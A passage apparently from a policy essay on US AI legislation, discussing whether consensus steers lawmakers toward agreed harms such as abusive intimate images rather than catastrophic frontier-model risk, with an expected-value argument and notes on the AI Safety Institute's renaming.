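The enactment column is the most informative, because legislatures have had time to act on all of these harms. It suggests that agreement on a goal is not enough to pass a federal law. KOSA failed because of disagreement over its means. The DEFIANCE Act has so far stalled without a comparable public fight, apparently for lack of attention.

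### Do lawmakers choose the right harms?

Even if consensus did produce lasting laws, it might steer lawmakers towards the harms people agree on, which need not be the largest. Congress has passed a law on intimate images but has held no floor vote on a bill to regulate frontier models. Someone who thinks a frontier model could kill millions of people would consider this a terrible way to set priorities.

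People disagree about the size of the larger harm. Suppose a law on frontier models would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. If the reduction is one in 1,000, the law saves 10,000 lives a year on average. If it is one in a million, the law saves ten. If the danger is imaginary, the law saves nobody and only costs money. It usually takes a disaster to settle such arguments, so legislators who wait for agreement will tend to act late on any harm that has not happened yet. If they act sooner, they will sometimes burden people to prevent harms that were never going to happen.

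It is less clear that acting on the agreed harms hinders action on the others. The Take It Down Act used very little floor time, and the Speaker had his own reasons for not scheduling the frontier bills. Generated abuse images also do grave harm to identifiable people. The stronger concern is that a politician who has voted for one popular AI law can tell voters she has dealt with AI, and few of them will ask which harms the law covers.

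Judging rules by how long they last has a similar bias, because the easiest rule to keep is one that requires nothing of anyone, which nobody has a reason to oppose. A short-lived rule about a large danger may do more good than a permanent one about a small danger, and it can have effects that outlast it. To help carry out Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, which his officials renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The SAFE AI Act would now give that office new powers.
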